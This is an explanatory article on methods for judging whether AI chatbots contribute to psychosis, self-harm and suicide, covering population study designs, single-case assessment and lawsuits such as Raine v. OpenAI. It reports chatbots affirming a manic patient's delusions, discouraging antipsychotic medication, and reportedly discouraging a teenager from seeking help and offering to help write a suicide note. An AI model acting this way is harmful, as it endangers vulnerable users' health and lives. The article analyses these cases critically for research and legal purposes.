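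*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Reddit posts. The researchers identified people who had written phrases such as "my Replika" and compared all their posts from the year before their first post on a Replika forum with those from the year after. After matching on earlier activity and language, they had 1,984 Replika users and three comparison groups. One group posted on forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, another on forums about voice assistants, and the third on forums about films or cute animals. People in the third group had no starting date, so the researchers gave each of them a placebo date.

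The table shows how much more the share of posts with each kind of language rose among Replika users, in percentage points.

| Language detected by software | Against other chatbots' users | Against voice-assistant users | Against people who didn't post about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Depression | 1.28 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| Loneliness | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

All nine differences are statistically significant, and they are some of the most direct evidence that companion chatbots might make people worse. Yuan and colleagues checked that the groups had followed parallel trends before the starting date, but the groups could still have diverged afterwards because of an event that led people to Replika. One of the 18 companion-app users they interviewed had lost a partner and chose a chatbot character with a similar outlook. A bereavement could make someone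 lonelier over the following year with or without a chatbot, and comparing that person with film fans would not remove its effect.

The starting date is another problem because someone's first forum post may come long after their first conversation with Replika. The researchers also identified users from posts written after January 2023, and the company restricted erotic role play shortly after that date. Some people may have joined a forum to protest the restriction, in which case the study would partly measure the distress of losing a companion. Because the study covers everything users posted, discussing loneliness on a Replika forum could itself raise the score.

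### When a company changes the chatbot for everyone

If a change reaches everyone on the same day, researchers may have no unaffected group for comparison. They can instead use an interrupted time series, which forecasts the outcome from its earlier trend and seasonal pattern and compares the forecast with what happened. Data already exist for some outcomes. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), which tracks a Reddit forum over time, reports that posts about emotional engagement, such as using ChatGPT for mental health support, began to rise in May 2024, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4o. The timing is consistent with the new model changing how people used ChatGPT, but it doesn't show whether they became more or less ill.

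OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in stages. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), it made GPT-5 the default in August 2025, temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users after protests, and ended access for software developers in February 2026. Researchers could compare free users, who lost the model, with paying users, who got it back. But paying users may have been more attached to GPT-4o, so the two groups might have fared differently even without the difference in access.

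Many users said they were grieving. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), one user credits GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression, and a Japanese user in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) reports crying all morning. These posts are evidence of distress, but people who felt relieved or didn't notice the change had less reason to post.

Losing a chatbot can also affect people differently from never having had it. Suppose GPT-4o had been raising someone's depression score by 2 points, and its removal causes a month of grief that adds 3. The score would rise by 1 point, and researchers who stopped measuring that month would wrongly conclude that GPT-4o had been protecting the user. They need to follow people until the grief passes. The same applies to Replika's restriction, where researchers could compare users who had romantic relationships with the chatbot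 to those who treated it as a friend.

Age limits offer a more natural comparison group. Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended conversations on 25 November 2025, so researchers could compare the change in self-harm among 16- and 17-year-olds with the change among 18- and 19-year-olds. However, *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports that enforcement is weak and that young people can easily sign up with a false age. If half of the affected minors kept their access, this comparison would show only about half of the effect of losing it. Losing access could raise or lower self-harm. One teenager in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) said the app had helped them manage their mental health, "but now I cannot use it because I am still a minor".

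If suicidal messages fall after a chatbot adds new crisis safeguards, users may be safer, or they may have learned that the word "suicide" brings up a hotline number and stopped typing it. To tell which, researchers would need an outcome recorded outside the chatbot, such as hospital treatment for self-harm.

National blocks and outages come closest to random assignment, because their timing has little to do with any user's health. Economists have used Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT in 2023 to study software developers' output. A similar study could compare psychiatric emergencies in Italy and its neighbours, although few people relied on ChatGPT for support then and some could get around the ban. Research on outages has also focused on other topics. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* analyses Reddit discussions of a ChatGPT outage in December 2024, and *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*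 (2026) is a diary study of office workers.

An outage is too short to reveal an effect on suicide. At the rate used earlier, about 300 of ChatGPT's weekly users would die by suicide each day even if the chatbot had no effect, which is about 50 during a four-hour worldwide outage. If losing the chatbot raised the rate by 5%, two or three more people would die, but chance alone commonly changes such a count by about 7. Detecting the increase with 80% power would take ten or eleven days of complete outage and death records from the whole world. Crisis-line calls would be a better outcome to measure because they are more frequent.

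No published study appears to have measured how any of these changes affected diagnosed illness or treated self-harm.

### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

Researchers can disagree for years about an interrupted time series, even when the records are good and the date of the event is known exactly. On 31 March 2017, Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a series about a girl's suicide. Two years later, a team led by Jeffrey Bridge reported that the suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 17 had been 28.9% higher than expected in April 2017. The team estimated 195 extra deaths by the end of 2017, according to the US National Institute of Mental Health notice *Release of "13 Reasons Why" Associated with Increase in Youth Suicide Rates*. Homicides did not change significantly, which was evidence against a wider social disturbance as the cause.

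But the increase was mainly among boys, although the series was about a girl, and the rate had already been higher than forecast in March. In *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, Romer (2020) removed the long-term trend from the same data and found that the April increase among boys was no larger than the March one. Suicide among young men had been rising for years, including by 20% between 2016 and 2017. If a forecast underestimates such a trend, part of the trend will look like an effect of the series. In a hypothetical example, 129 deaths would be 29% more than a forecast of 100, but only 7.5% more than a forecast of 120.

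Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Comment*, disputed nearly all of this. They pointed out that their models did include trend and season, that Romer's had left out season, and that Netflix had shown trailers throughout March. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"*, replied that the team's forecasting method allowed only for straight-line trends. He also cited research in which Google searches about suicide had not risen noticeably before April, which makes the trailers a less likely cause.

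Other teams did find increases. Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States*, found one only among young people, with signs that it was larger in girls. In Ontario, a study listed in *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality* counted 40 more suicides than expected among people under 30 over nine months, a rise of 18%. Romer then analysed weekly figures for 2013 to 2018. The apparent effect disappeared once he allowed for the usual rise in adolescent suicides in spring and drop during the summer holidays, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Seasonal Changes in Adolescent Suicide Explain Controversial "13 Reasons Why" Findings*. He was still answering further criticism in a *Letter to the Editor* (2023).

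Romer is more convincing about boys, because an increase that began before the series was released is hard to attribute to it. The series may still have had a smaller effect on girls. Harm to some viewers could also be offset in national totals by benefit to others. In a survey about the second season, young adults who stopped watching partway were at greater risk of suicide afterwards, while those who finished it were at lower risk, though viewers chose whether to stop.

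Chatbots are harder to study this way than a television series because people adopt them gradually and companies update them often. With so many dates to choose from, a researcher could easily find one that happens to precede a rise in suicides. Researchers should publish their choice of date, age group, outcome and forecasting method before they look at the results. Character.AI's age limit took effect in late November, so researchers studying it would also have to allow for the effects of the school year.

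### Checks that can expose a false result

One check is to repeat the analysis with an outcome that chatbots can't affect. If admissions for appendicitis also cluster in heavy-use weeks, then being unwell probably leads people to chat more, and the same may be true of psychosis. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because the check can only reveal causes that affect both outcomes. The homicide comparison in the *13 Reasons Why* study, for example, could not reveal a seasonal pattern specific to adolescent suicide.

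Researchers can also test whether chatbot use seems to affect relapses that came before it. Heavy use that begins after a relapse can't have caused it, so if later use predicts relapse just as well as earlier use does, something else explains the link. Suppose the 25 early relapses in the worked example all began in the two weeks before heavy use. That is 12.5 a week, almost four times the 3.3 a week in the remaining 42 weeks. This would be a strong sign that relapse leads to heavy use, but it would not prove that heavy use was harmless, because heavy use could also cause relapses.

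For confounders nobody measured, researchers can calculate how strong one would have to be to explain the result. Suppose lost sleep is a times as common in heavy-use weeks and makes relapse b times as likely. At most, it could create a false rate ratio of

a × b ÷ (a + b − 1)

If a and b are both 3, the most it could create is 9 ÷ 5, or 1.8. This would not fully explain the original ratio of 2.4. Setting a and b equal and solving for them gives the E-value, the smallest strength that would be enough:

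E-value = ratio + √(ratio × (ratio − 1))

To explain away the ratio of 2.4, which has an E-value of about 4.1, lost sleep would have to be about four times as common in heavy-use weeks and make relapse about four times as likely. Most confounders are unlikely to be that strong, but the sleeplessness of mania could be. For the corrected ratio of 1.2, the E-value is only 1.6. A high E-value does not rule out reverse causation or wrong dates. In the example, misdated relapses account for most of the apparent effect without any confounder.

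### Linking chatbot use to health records

Chatbot companies hold most of the usage data these designs need. They can see when someone wrote and for how long, which model version replied, whether a safeguard was active and when each update reached each user. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), researchers used software to classify more than 3 million conversations and tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. Outsiders could not have done either without OpenAI's help.

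But a company usually doesn't know what happens to its users' health. If someone stops writing, OpenAI can't tell whether they recovered, switched to Claude or died. Someone has to link the company's records to those of hospitals and death registries, as Morrin and colleagues also propose for donated transcripts.

Users would give permission for specific records to be used, including death records, and could withdraw it later. An independent organisation would replace each person's name with a unique code, using the same code in the company's data and the health records. The company would supply daily summaries, such as minutes of use, time of day and model version, and the health system would supply dates of symptoms, admissions and self-harm. Researchers would analyse the combined data on a secure computer without seeing names. They could answer many questions without reading any messages,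 and ask for separate permission when they needed the text.

It would be best to ask people to take part while they are well, because someone who believes that a company is watching them will probably refuse, and someone who has died can't be asked. Even then, the people who agree may differ from those who don't. This matters less in a self-controlled study, which compares each person with themselves at different times, but the result might still not apply to people who refused.

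The number of participants needed is manageable. In the study of people with schizophrenia mentioned earlier, 104 of 200 relapsed within a year of leaving hospital. At that rate, researchers would need about 385 similar patients to observe 200 relapses, or about 1,500 if only a quarter of patients had both heavy-use and lighter-use weeks. About 0.6% of the general adult population attempts suicide each year, so the same calculation for suicide attempts gives about 133,000 people, a small fraction of ChatGPT's users.

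Companies have little reason to volunteer for research that might show their product to be dangerous. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) recommends that lawmakers require transparency to build the evidence base, and that they review the effects of chatbot laws after passing them. Lawmakers could usefully require a public record of when each model and safeguard reached each group of users. If an update takes six weeks to reach everyone, outsiders who know only the announcement date will count some people still using the old version as protected.

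## Judging whether a chatbot contributed to a single person's crisis

A psychiatrist may have to decide whether a patient should stay off ChatGPT, and a coroner or a court may have to explain a death. They can learn from studies of thousands of users how often chatbots do harm, but not whether a chatbot harmed a particular person. Nobody can observe how that person would have fared without the chatbot. But investigators of a single case often have evidence that large studies lack, including the full conversations and accounts from people who saw what the person did next.

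Anyone assessing a case should first decide which outcome they are asking about and what they are comparing the chatbot with. For example, ChatGPT might have played no part in the start of a man's psychosis but still have persuaded him to refuse treatment. They should then build a dated timeline from records made at the time, such as messages and prescriptions, because people remember events differently once they know how things turned out.

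### Six kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What would point to the chatbot | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Heavy use began before the first symptoms | The first symptoms may have been too mild for anyone to notice |
| Prior history | The person had never been ill like this before | Everyone with a psychotic illness has a first episode, usually without a chatbot |
| Dose | Symptoms grew after use increased | A worsening illness can also increase use |
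| Stopping and resuming | The person improved after stopping and relapsed after resuming | Treatment often begins on the day the chatbot goes |
| Rival causes | Nothing else explains the crisis as well | Several causes can act together |
| Content of replies | The chatbot suggested a specific step, and the person soon took it | The person may already have decided to take it |

Evidence suggests that a chatbot contributed to a crisis only if that evidence would be less likely had the chatbot made no difference. Weeks of intense conversation before a delusion are weak evidence, because the early stages of the delusion may have caused the conversation. The evidence is much stronger if the chatbot was the first to suggest stopping a medicine and the person stopped taking it the next day.

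Replaying the conversation with a safer chatbot can show what the person would probably have read instead, but not how they would have reacted.

### A man who became manic after taking drugs

Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, had unusually good evidence because their patient, a man in his 30s in England, gave them a transcript of a long conversation with GPT-4o. He had taken psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event. After a week of euphoria and racing thoughts, with about five hours' sleep in six nights, he went to an emergency department. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected.

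The timing is weak evidence about the chatbot's role, because the conversations and the symptoms both followed the drug use, and the report doesn't establish whether the conversations or the symptoms came first. The patient had no psychiatric history, although he had used AI for several years and took ketamine and psilocybin a few times a year. Heavy drug use and intense conversations occurred in the same week, so his history doesn't show which of them was responsible. His partner described the conversations as prolonged and emotional, but nobody recorded how long he chatted each day. He had also lost a great deal of sleep and was under stress from work, gambling debts and the death of a parent some years earlier.

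The effect of stopping the chatbot is also hard to interpret. Hospital staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan, and he improved over the next two weeks, but they also gave him olanzapine (an antipsychotic), sleeping tablets and therapy. After a period at home, where the plan still restricted his chatbot use, he entered a private hospital and was mildly manic at first. He then refused olanzapine and still recovered over the following weeks.

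The chatbot's replies are the best evidence that it contributed to his crisis. ChatGPT told him that his brain was "finally unboxed" and that his awakening could look like mania from the outside. It discouraged him from taking olanzapine and suggested ways to promote his revelations. It also gave some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. The transcript doesn't show him asking for such supportive replies, though he might have done so in another chat.

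The evidence supports different answers for different outcomes.

| Question | Answer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did ChatGPT start the mania? | Probably not | The drugs and lost sleep could explain it |
| Did it strengthen his delusions? | Probably | It elaborated on them for days, and he and his partner both thought it had amplified them |
| Did it lead him to refuse olanzapine in the emergency department? | It probably contributed | He named its advice as an influence |

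The last answer is less certain than it looks, because he refused olanzapine again weeks later, after the restriction had begun, so he might have refused it the first time without any advice from ChatGPT. He himself called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis", but by then staff had taught him about the limits of AI health advice, so part of that explanation may have come from them.

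He later gave the same prompt to a different language model and got a reply suggesting that he speak to a doctor, so a better reply was possible. But he was ignoring his doctors, family and friends at the time, and might have ignored that reply too.

Shah and Morrin similarly consider the drugs the more likely cause of his illness and call the chatbot's contribution to it speculative, but they count the chatbot as one of several interacting factors in his behaviour, engagement with treatment and decline.

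### Scoring the case like a drug side effect

To judge whether a medicine caused one patient's symptoms, many doctors use the WHO-UMC system. It comes from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs an international database of suspected side effects. A drug is a "possible" cause if the timing is reasonable but an illness or another drug could also explain the event. It is a "probable" cause if other explanations are unlikely and the patient improved after stopping the drug. It is a "certain" cause if no other explanation is plausible and, when that test is needed, the event also returns after the patient resumes the drug. Shah and Morrin's patient would be a "possible" case.

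The Naranjo scale, which Canadian researchers published in 1981, assigns points to similar judgments. The last column applies it to the onset of the man's mania.

| Question | Yes | No | This patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the event come after the exposure? | +2 | −1 | 0 or +2 |
| Did it improve after stopping? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
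| Did it return after resuming? | +2 | −1 | 0 (not tried) |
| Could other causes alone explain it? | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 (not tried) |
| Was there a toxic amount in the blood? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 (unknown) |
| Had a similar exposure caused it before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 |

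The total is 1 or 3, depending on how we treat the uncertain timing. Either score rates as "possible" (1 to 4), below "probable" (5 to 8) and "definite" (9 or more).

Neither system includes a question about what the chatbot wrote. If ChatGPT had urged the man to take olanzapine and stay in hospital, his score would have been the same. The systems were made for pills, which have the same contents whatever the patient believes. A chatbot's replies depend on what the user writes, so a sicker person may get worse replies.

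Both systems also treat other causes as alternatives to the suspected one, but the chatbot may have done harm through one of those other causes. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man with a first psychotic episode who improved little after six weeks on an antipsychotic. He was spending hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. The missed doses could explain his poor progress, but the chatbot may be part of the reason he missed them.

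His clinicians switched him to long-acting injections and agreed limits on his chatbot use at about the same time. His delusions weakened over three months, and his stability closely tracked how consistently he accepted the injections. The medicine probably caused much of the improvement, but we can't tell how much talking to Noah less helped. Changing one thing at a time would have been more informative but would have delayed his treatment.

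Resuming use of the chatbot would be a useful test, but no doctor should ask a patient recovering from psychosis to do it. Some patients will return to a chatbot anyway, and a clinician who has been recording each week how they sleep and how firmly they hold the delusion can then see whether either changes. A patient may not improve after stopping even if the chatbot contributed to the crisis, because a delusion can persist after the conversations that strengthened it have ended.

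### Sophie Rottenberg's conversations

After a death, investigators can't observe what happens when the person stops or resumes using the chatbot, so they use a psychological autopsy. They interview relatives, friends and clinicians and read available records to reconstruct the person's last weeks. Psychologists in Los Angeles developed the method in the 1950s to help a coroner decide whether unclear deaths were suicides. It can uncover an untreated depression or a recent loss, but it wasn't designed to measure how much each cause contributed.

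The main weakness of a psychological autopsy is that it relies on what other people noticed. In the autumn of 2024, Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American health policy analyst, told her family that she was anxious and sleeping badly. By Thanksgiving she was calling it depression, and in early February 2025 she died by suicide. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), her parents, best friend and therapist had not known how bad things were. Months later, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT therapist Sophie called Harry. A psychological autopsy done before then would have missed most of her suicidal crisis.

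The chat log fills that gap, but anyone who has read it will find warning signs in ordinary memories, so investigators should interview relatives before showing them the conversations. They could also ask some raters to assess the risk from the user's messages alone, then show them the chatbot's replies and see whether their view of what happened changes.

Whether ChatGPT contributed depends on what it is compared with.

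| Alternative | What would have had to happen to change the outcome |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | She told someone else, or the crisis was milder |
| ChatGPT with different replies | The replies persuaded her to tell someone who could help |
| A trained human listener | The listener recognised the danger and got her to care in time |

Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people. This is plausible, because someone who has already told a sympathetic listener may feel less need to tell another. But many suicidal people tell nobody even without a chatbot. If she would have told nobody anyway, the chatbot didn't take the place of a person she would have confided in, and the conversations might even have kept her distress from growing for a time.

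The log could help decide between these possibilities. It would support Reiley's view if her daughter wrote about wanting to tell her parents and dropped the idea after ChatGPT's reply. If ChatGPT repeatedly urged her to tell them and she refused each time, that would count against Reiley's view. Her behaviour in any earlier crises would also matter. NPR reports that ChatGPT recommended 988, the American crisis line, but that nobody knows whether she contacted it.

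A human therapist who heard the same things could have assessed the risk and tried to arrange care. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a person with suicidal intent needs to be connected to someone trained to do this. ChatGPT could talk about the danger she was in but did not involve anyone else. A failure to act is harder to link to a death than a harmful suggestion, because we have to estimate whether she would have accepted help and whether it would have worked.

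Suppose 100 people are in a similar position. A better reply would persuade 30 of them to tell someone, and 15 of those 30 would survive when they otherwise would have died. Yet for any one of the 100, the better reply would probably have changed nothing. Some American states let patients claim damages for a lost chance of survival when a doctor is negligent, and that approach fits this situation better than an all-or-nothing verdict.

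Reiley and her husband chose not to sue.

### What coroners and courts ask

A coroner in England may record that something contributed to a death without deciding whether anyone is liable for damages. In 2022, a London coroner found that material on social media had contributed in a more than minimal way to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old with depression. A coroner could reach a similar finding about a chatbot without treating it as the only or main cause.

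A court that awards damages usually needs more. In a civil case, the family has to show that causation is more likely than not.

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| But-for cause | Would the harm have happened without the defendant's wrongful conduct? |
| Substantial factor, used in California | Did the conduct contribute in more than a remote or trivial way? |
| The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation | Did manipulative or deceptive techniques lead someone to a harmful decision they would not otherwise have taken? |

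The substantial-factor test allows for several causes, but under California's standard jury instructions, conduct is generally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. The main exception is when two causes were each enough to produce the harm alone. So in most cases, the family still has to show that the person would probably have lived if not for the chatbot. Courts have also often treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the chain of causation, although there are exceptions.

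The EU rule concerns both a decision and its consequences, and it also covers decisions that are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A regulator might therefore act if a chatbot deceived someone into refusing treatment, even if treatment would not have changed the course of the illness. But the rule applies only if the chatbot used manipulative or deceptive techniques, and it is unclear whether ordinary sycophancy qualifies.

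Jurors may judge causation partly by how caring a reply sounds. Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, in *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, gave 298 people a story in which a patient harmed herself a few hours after talking to a human or AI therapist. When the therapist had been caring, participants thought it more likely that she would have harmed herself anyway. That inference is reasonable if coldness caused the harm, but a juror who relied on tone could easily miss harm from warm replies like those that encouraged Shah and Morrin's patient.

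### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) includes claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

The family of a teenager who died by suicide argues that ChatGPT's design led to his death. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that chat logs in the lawsuit show GPT-4o discouraging him from seeking mental health help and offering to help write a suicide note. The family also alleges that a safer alternative existed, because OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

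OpenAI responded to the complaint from Adam Raine's family in November 2025, saying that a full reading of his chats shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's claims that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. The company also said that he was taking a medication that could make such thoughts worse, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. OpenAI added that he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

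His earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT. They don't show that he would have died, since most people with suicidal thoughts never attempt suicide. They could also have made him more vulnerable to a harmful reply. The 100 referrals show that ChatGPT often gave the recommended response, but a chatbot can suggest a crisis line in one message and discourage someone from seeking help in another. A court would need to see what he wrote after each kind of reply, and how long before his death each reply came.

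Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* reports that OpenAI also named misuse of ChatGPT as a possible cause. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Insurance Journal (2025). This dispute is mostly about responsibility. If Adam got around a safeguard, the replies he then received could still have influenced him, and the question would be whether OpenAI should have built a better one.

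Outsiders can't yet weigh all of this evidence. OpenAI submitted the transcripts to the court under seal. In a December update to *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), it wrote that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT caused the death of the Raines' son. In February, a judge ordered the Raines' suit and 11 others to proceed together, despite the Raines' opposition (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that lawyers expected 50 or more. Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lead lawyers in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). In October, Tech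 Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. As of 1 December, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026).

Other courts have let similar cases proceed without deciding causation. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over the man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In May 2025, a Florida judge allowed most claims against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). At this stage a judge asks whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim, so these rulings are not evidence that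 a chatbot caused a death.

Prior illness will be a central issue in many of the suits. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports on a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. He would have to separate the chatbot's effect from that of an illness that can cause both delusions and suicide attempts on its own. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), in a University of Minnesota law journal, predicts that negligence and wrongful-death claims will probably depend on causation and the facts of each case.

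### From a relative risk to one person

Lawyers sometimes use population studies to estimate the chance that an exposure caused one person's illness. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 people have a crisis within a year without a chatbot, and 26 of every 1,000 similar people do with one. The relative risk (RR), which is the second rate divided by the first, is 1.3. Six of the 26 crises are extra, so the chance that the chatbot caused a particular one appears to be 6 ÷ 26, or 23%. In general,

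probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

| Relative risk | Probability of causation |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 5% |
| 1.3 | 23% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 75% |

Some American courts have therefore looked for a relative risk above 2 as a sign that causation is more likely than not. This rule can leave much harm uncompensated. In the earlier example of a 5% rise in suicides among ChatGPT's users, ChatGPT would cause 5,400 of 113,400 deaths a year. The chance that it caused any given death would be about 5%, so no family could win on this evidence alone.

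The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have warned that the formula can also give too low a figure, because it counts only extra events. In the example, 20 of the 26 people would have had a crisis that year anyway. Suppose the chatbot brought each of those 20 crises forward by three months and caused the other six. It would then have affected all 26 people, but the formula would still give 23%. If it had brought crises forward but added none, the relative risk for the year would be 1 and the formula would give zero.

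Hastening a death matters a great deal. Someone who dies in March instead of June loses three months of life, and the law generally treats hastening a death as causing it. With suicide, the loss may be much larger, because a person who survives until June may get treatment or recover.

The formula also gives too low a probability if a chatbot prevents some crises while causing others, because the two effects partly cancel out in the relative risk, as they do in the bounds on the harm share. In the example, if the chatbot prevented 10 of the original 20 crises, it must have caused 16 of the 26 that occurred, so the probability of causation would be 62% instead of 23%.

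An error in the study can instead make the probability of causation too high. In the invented study of heavy-use weeks, a relative risk of 2.4 would give a probability of 58%, but this would fall below 20% after the researchers corrected the dates of 25 relapses. Nobody yet has a reliable relative risk for chatbots and suicide or psychosis, so an expert who offers a court a precise probability is mostly guessing. Even a good estimate would describe an average user, and the replies in one person's log might be far better or worse than average.

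### Is suicide too poorly understood to blame a chatbot?

Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* argues that lawsuits blaming chatbots for suicides assume a much better understanding of suicide than anyone has. It cites a literature review in which about half of those who died by suicide had denied suicidal intent in the preceding week or month. It also describes a woman who attempted suicide after her mood changed suddenly during an evening out. At her last session, she would truthfully have told her psychiatrist that she wasn't considering it. It reasons that if experienced clinicians can't tell who will attempt suicide, lawyers can't know that someone would have lived without a chatbot.

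This is a good reason to distrust confident claims that a chatbot killed or saved someone. It applies equally to OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death.

The argument goes too far if it means that nobody can ever show that a chatbot contributed. Doctors can't predict which smokers will get lung cancer, but they know that smoking causes it. Investigators looking back also have evidence that a clinician predicting a crisis lacks, such as what the chatbot wrote on the last night and how the person replied. Because acute danger often passes within hours or days, a reply that helped someone get through the night could have made the difference, even if their hopelessness remained. Techdirt's objection that there is no evidence the hopelessness would have disappeared without the chatbot therefore doesn't rule out a contribution. The article also accepts that some conversations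 could make a crisis worse.

A company can breach a duty of care even if nobody can show that the breach changed the outcome. A lifeguard who falls asleep has failed in his duty even if the swimmer would have drowned anyway. The swimmer's family might not win damages, since a negligence claim needs proof that the breach caused the harm, but the pool should still replace the lifeguard. Similarly, regulators can require a company to fix a chatbot that discourages suicidal users from seeking help, without first proving that it caused a particular death.

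Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* argues that if companies are liable whenever someone later links a conversation to harm, they may respond to any mention of distress by giving a crisis number or ending the conversation. Some users would then feel rejected or go somewhere less safe. The risk is real, but it depends on how lawmakers define a company's duty. A company that could meet its duty by displaying a crisis number would have little reason to do more. But if the duty were to respond as a careful listener would, ending the conversation with a suicidal user could breach it.
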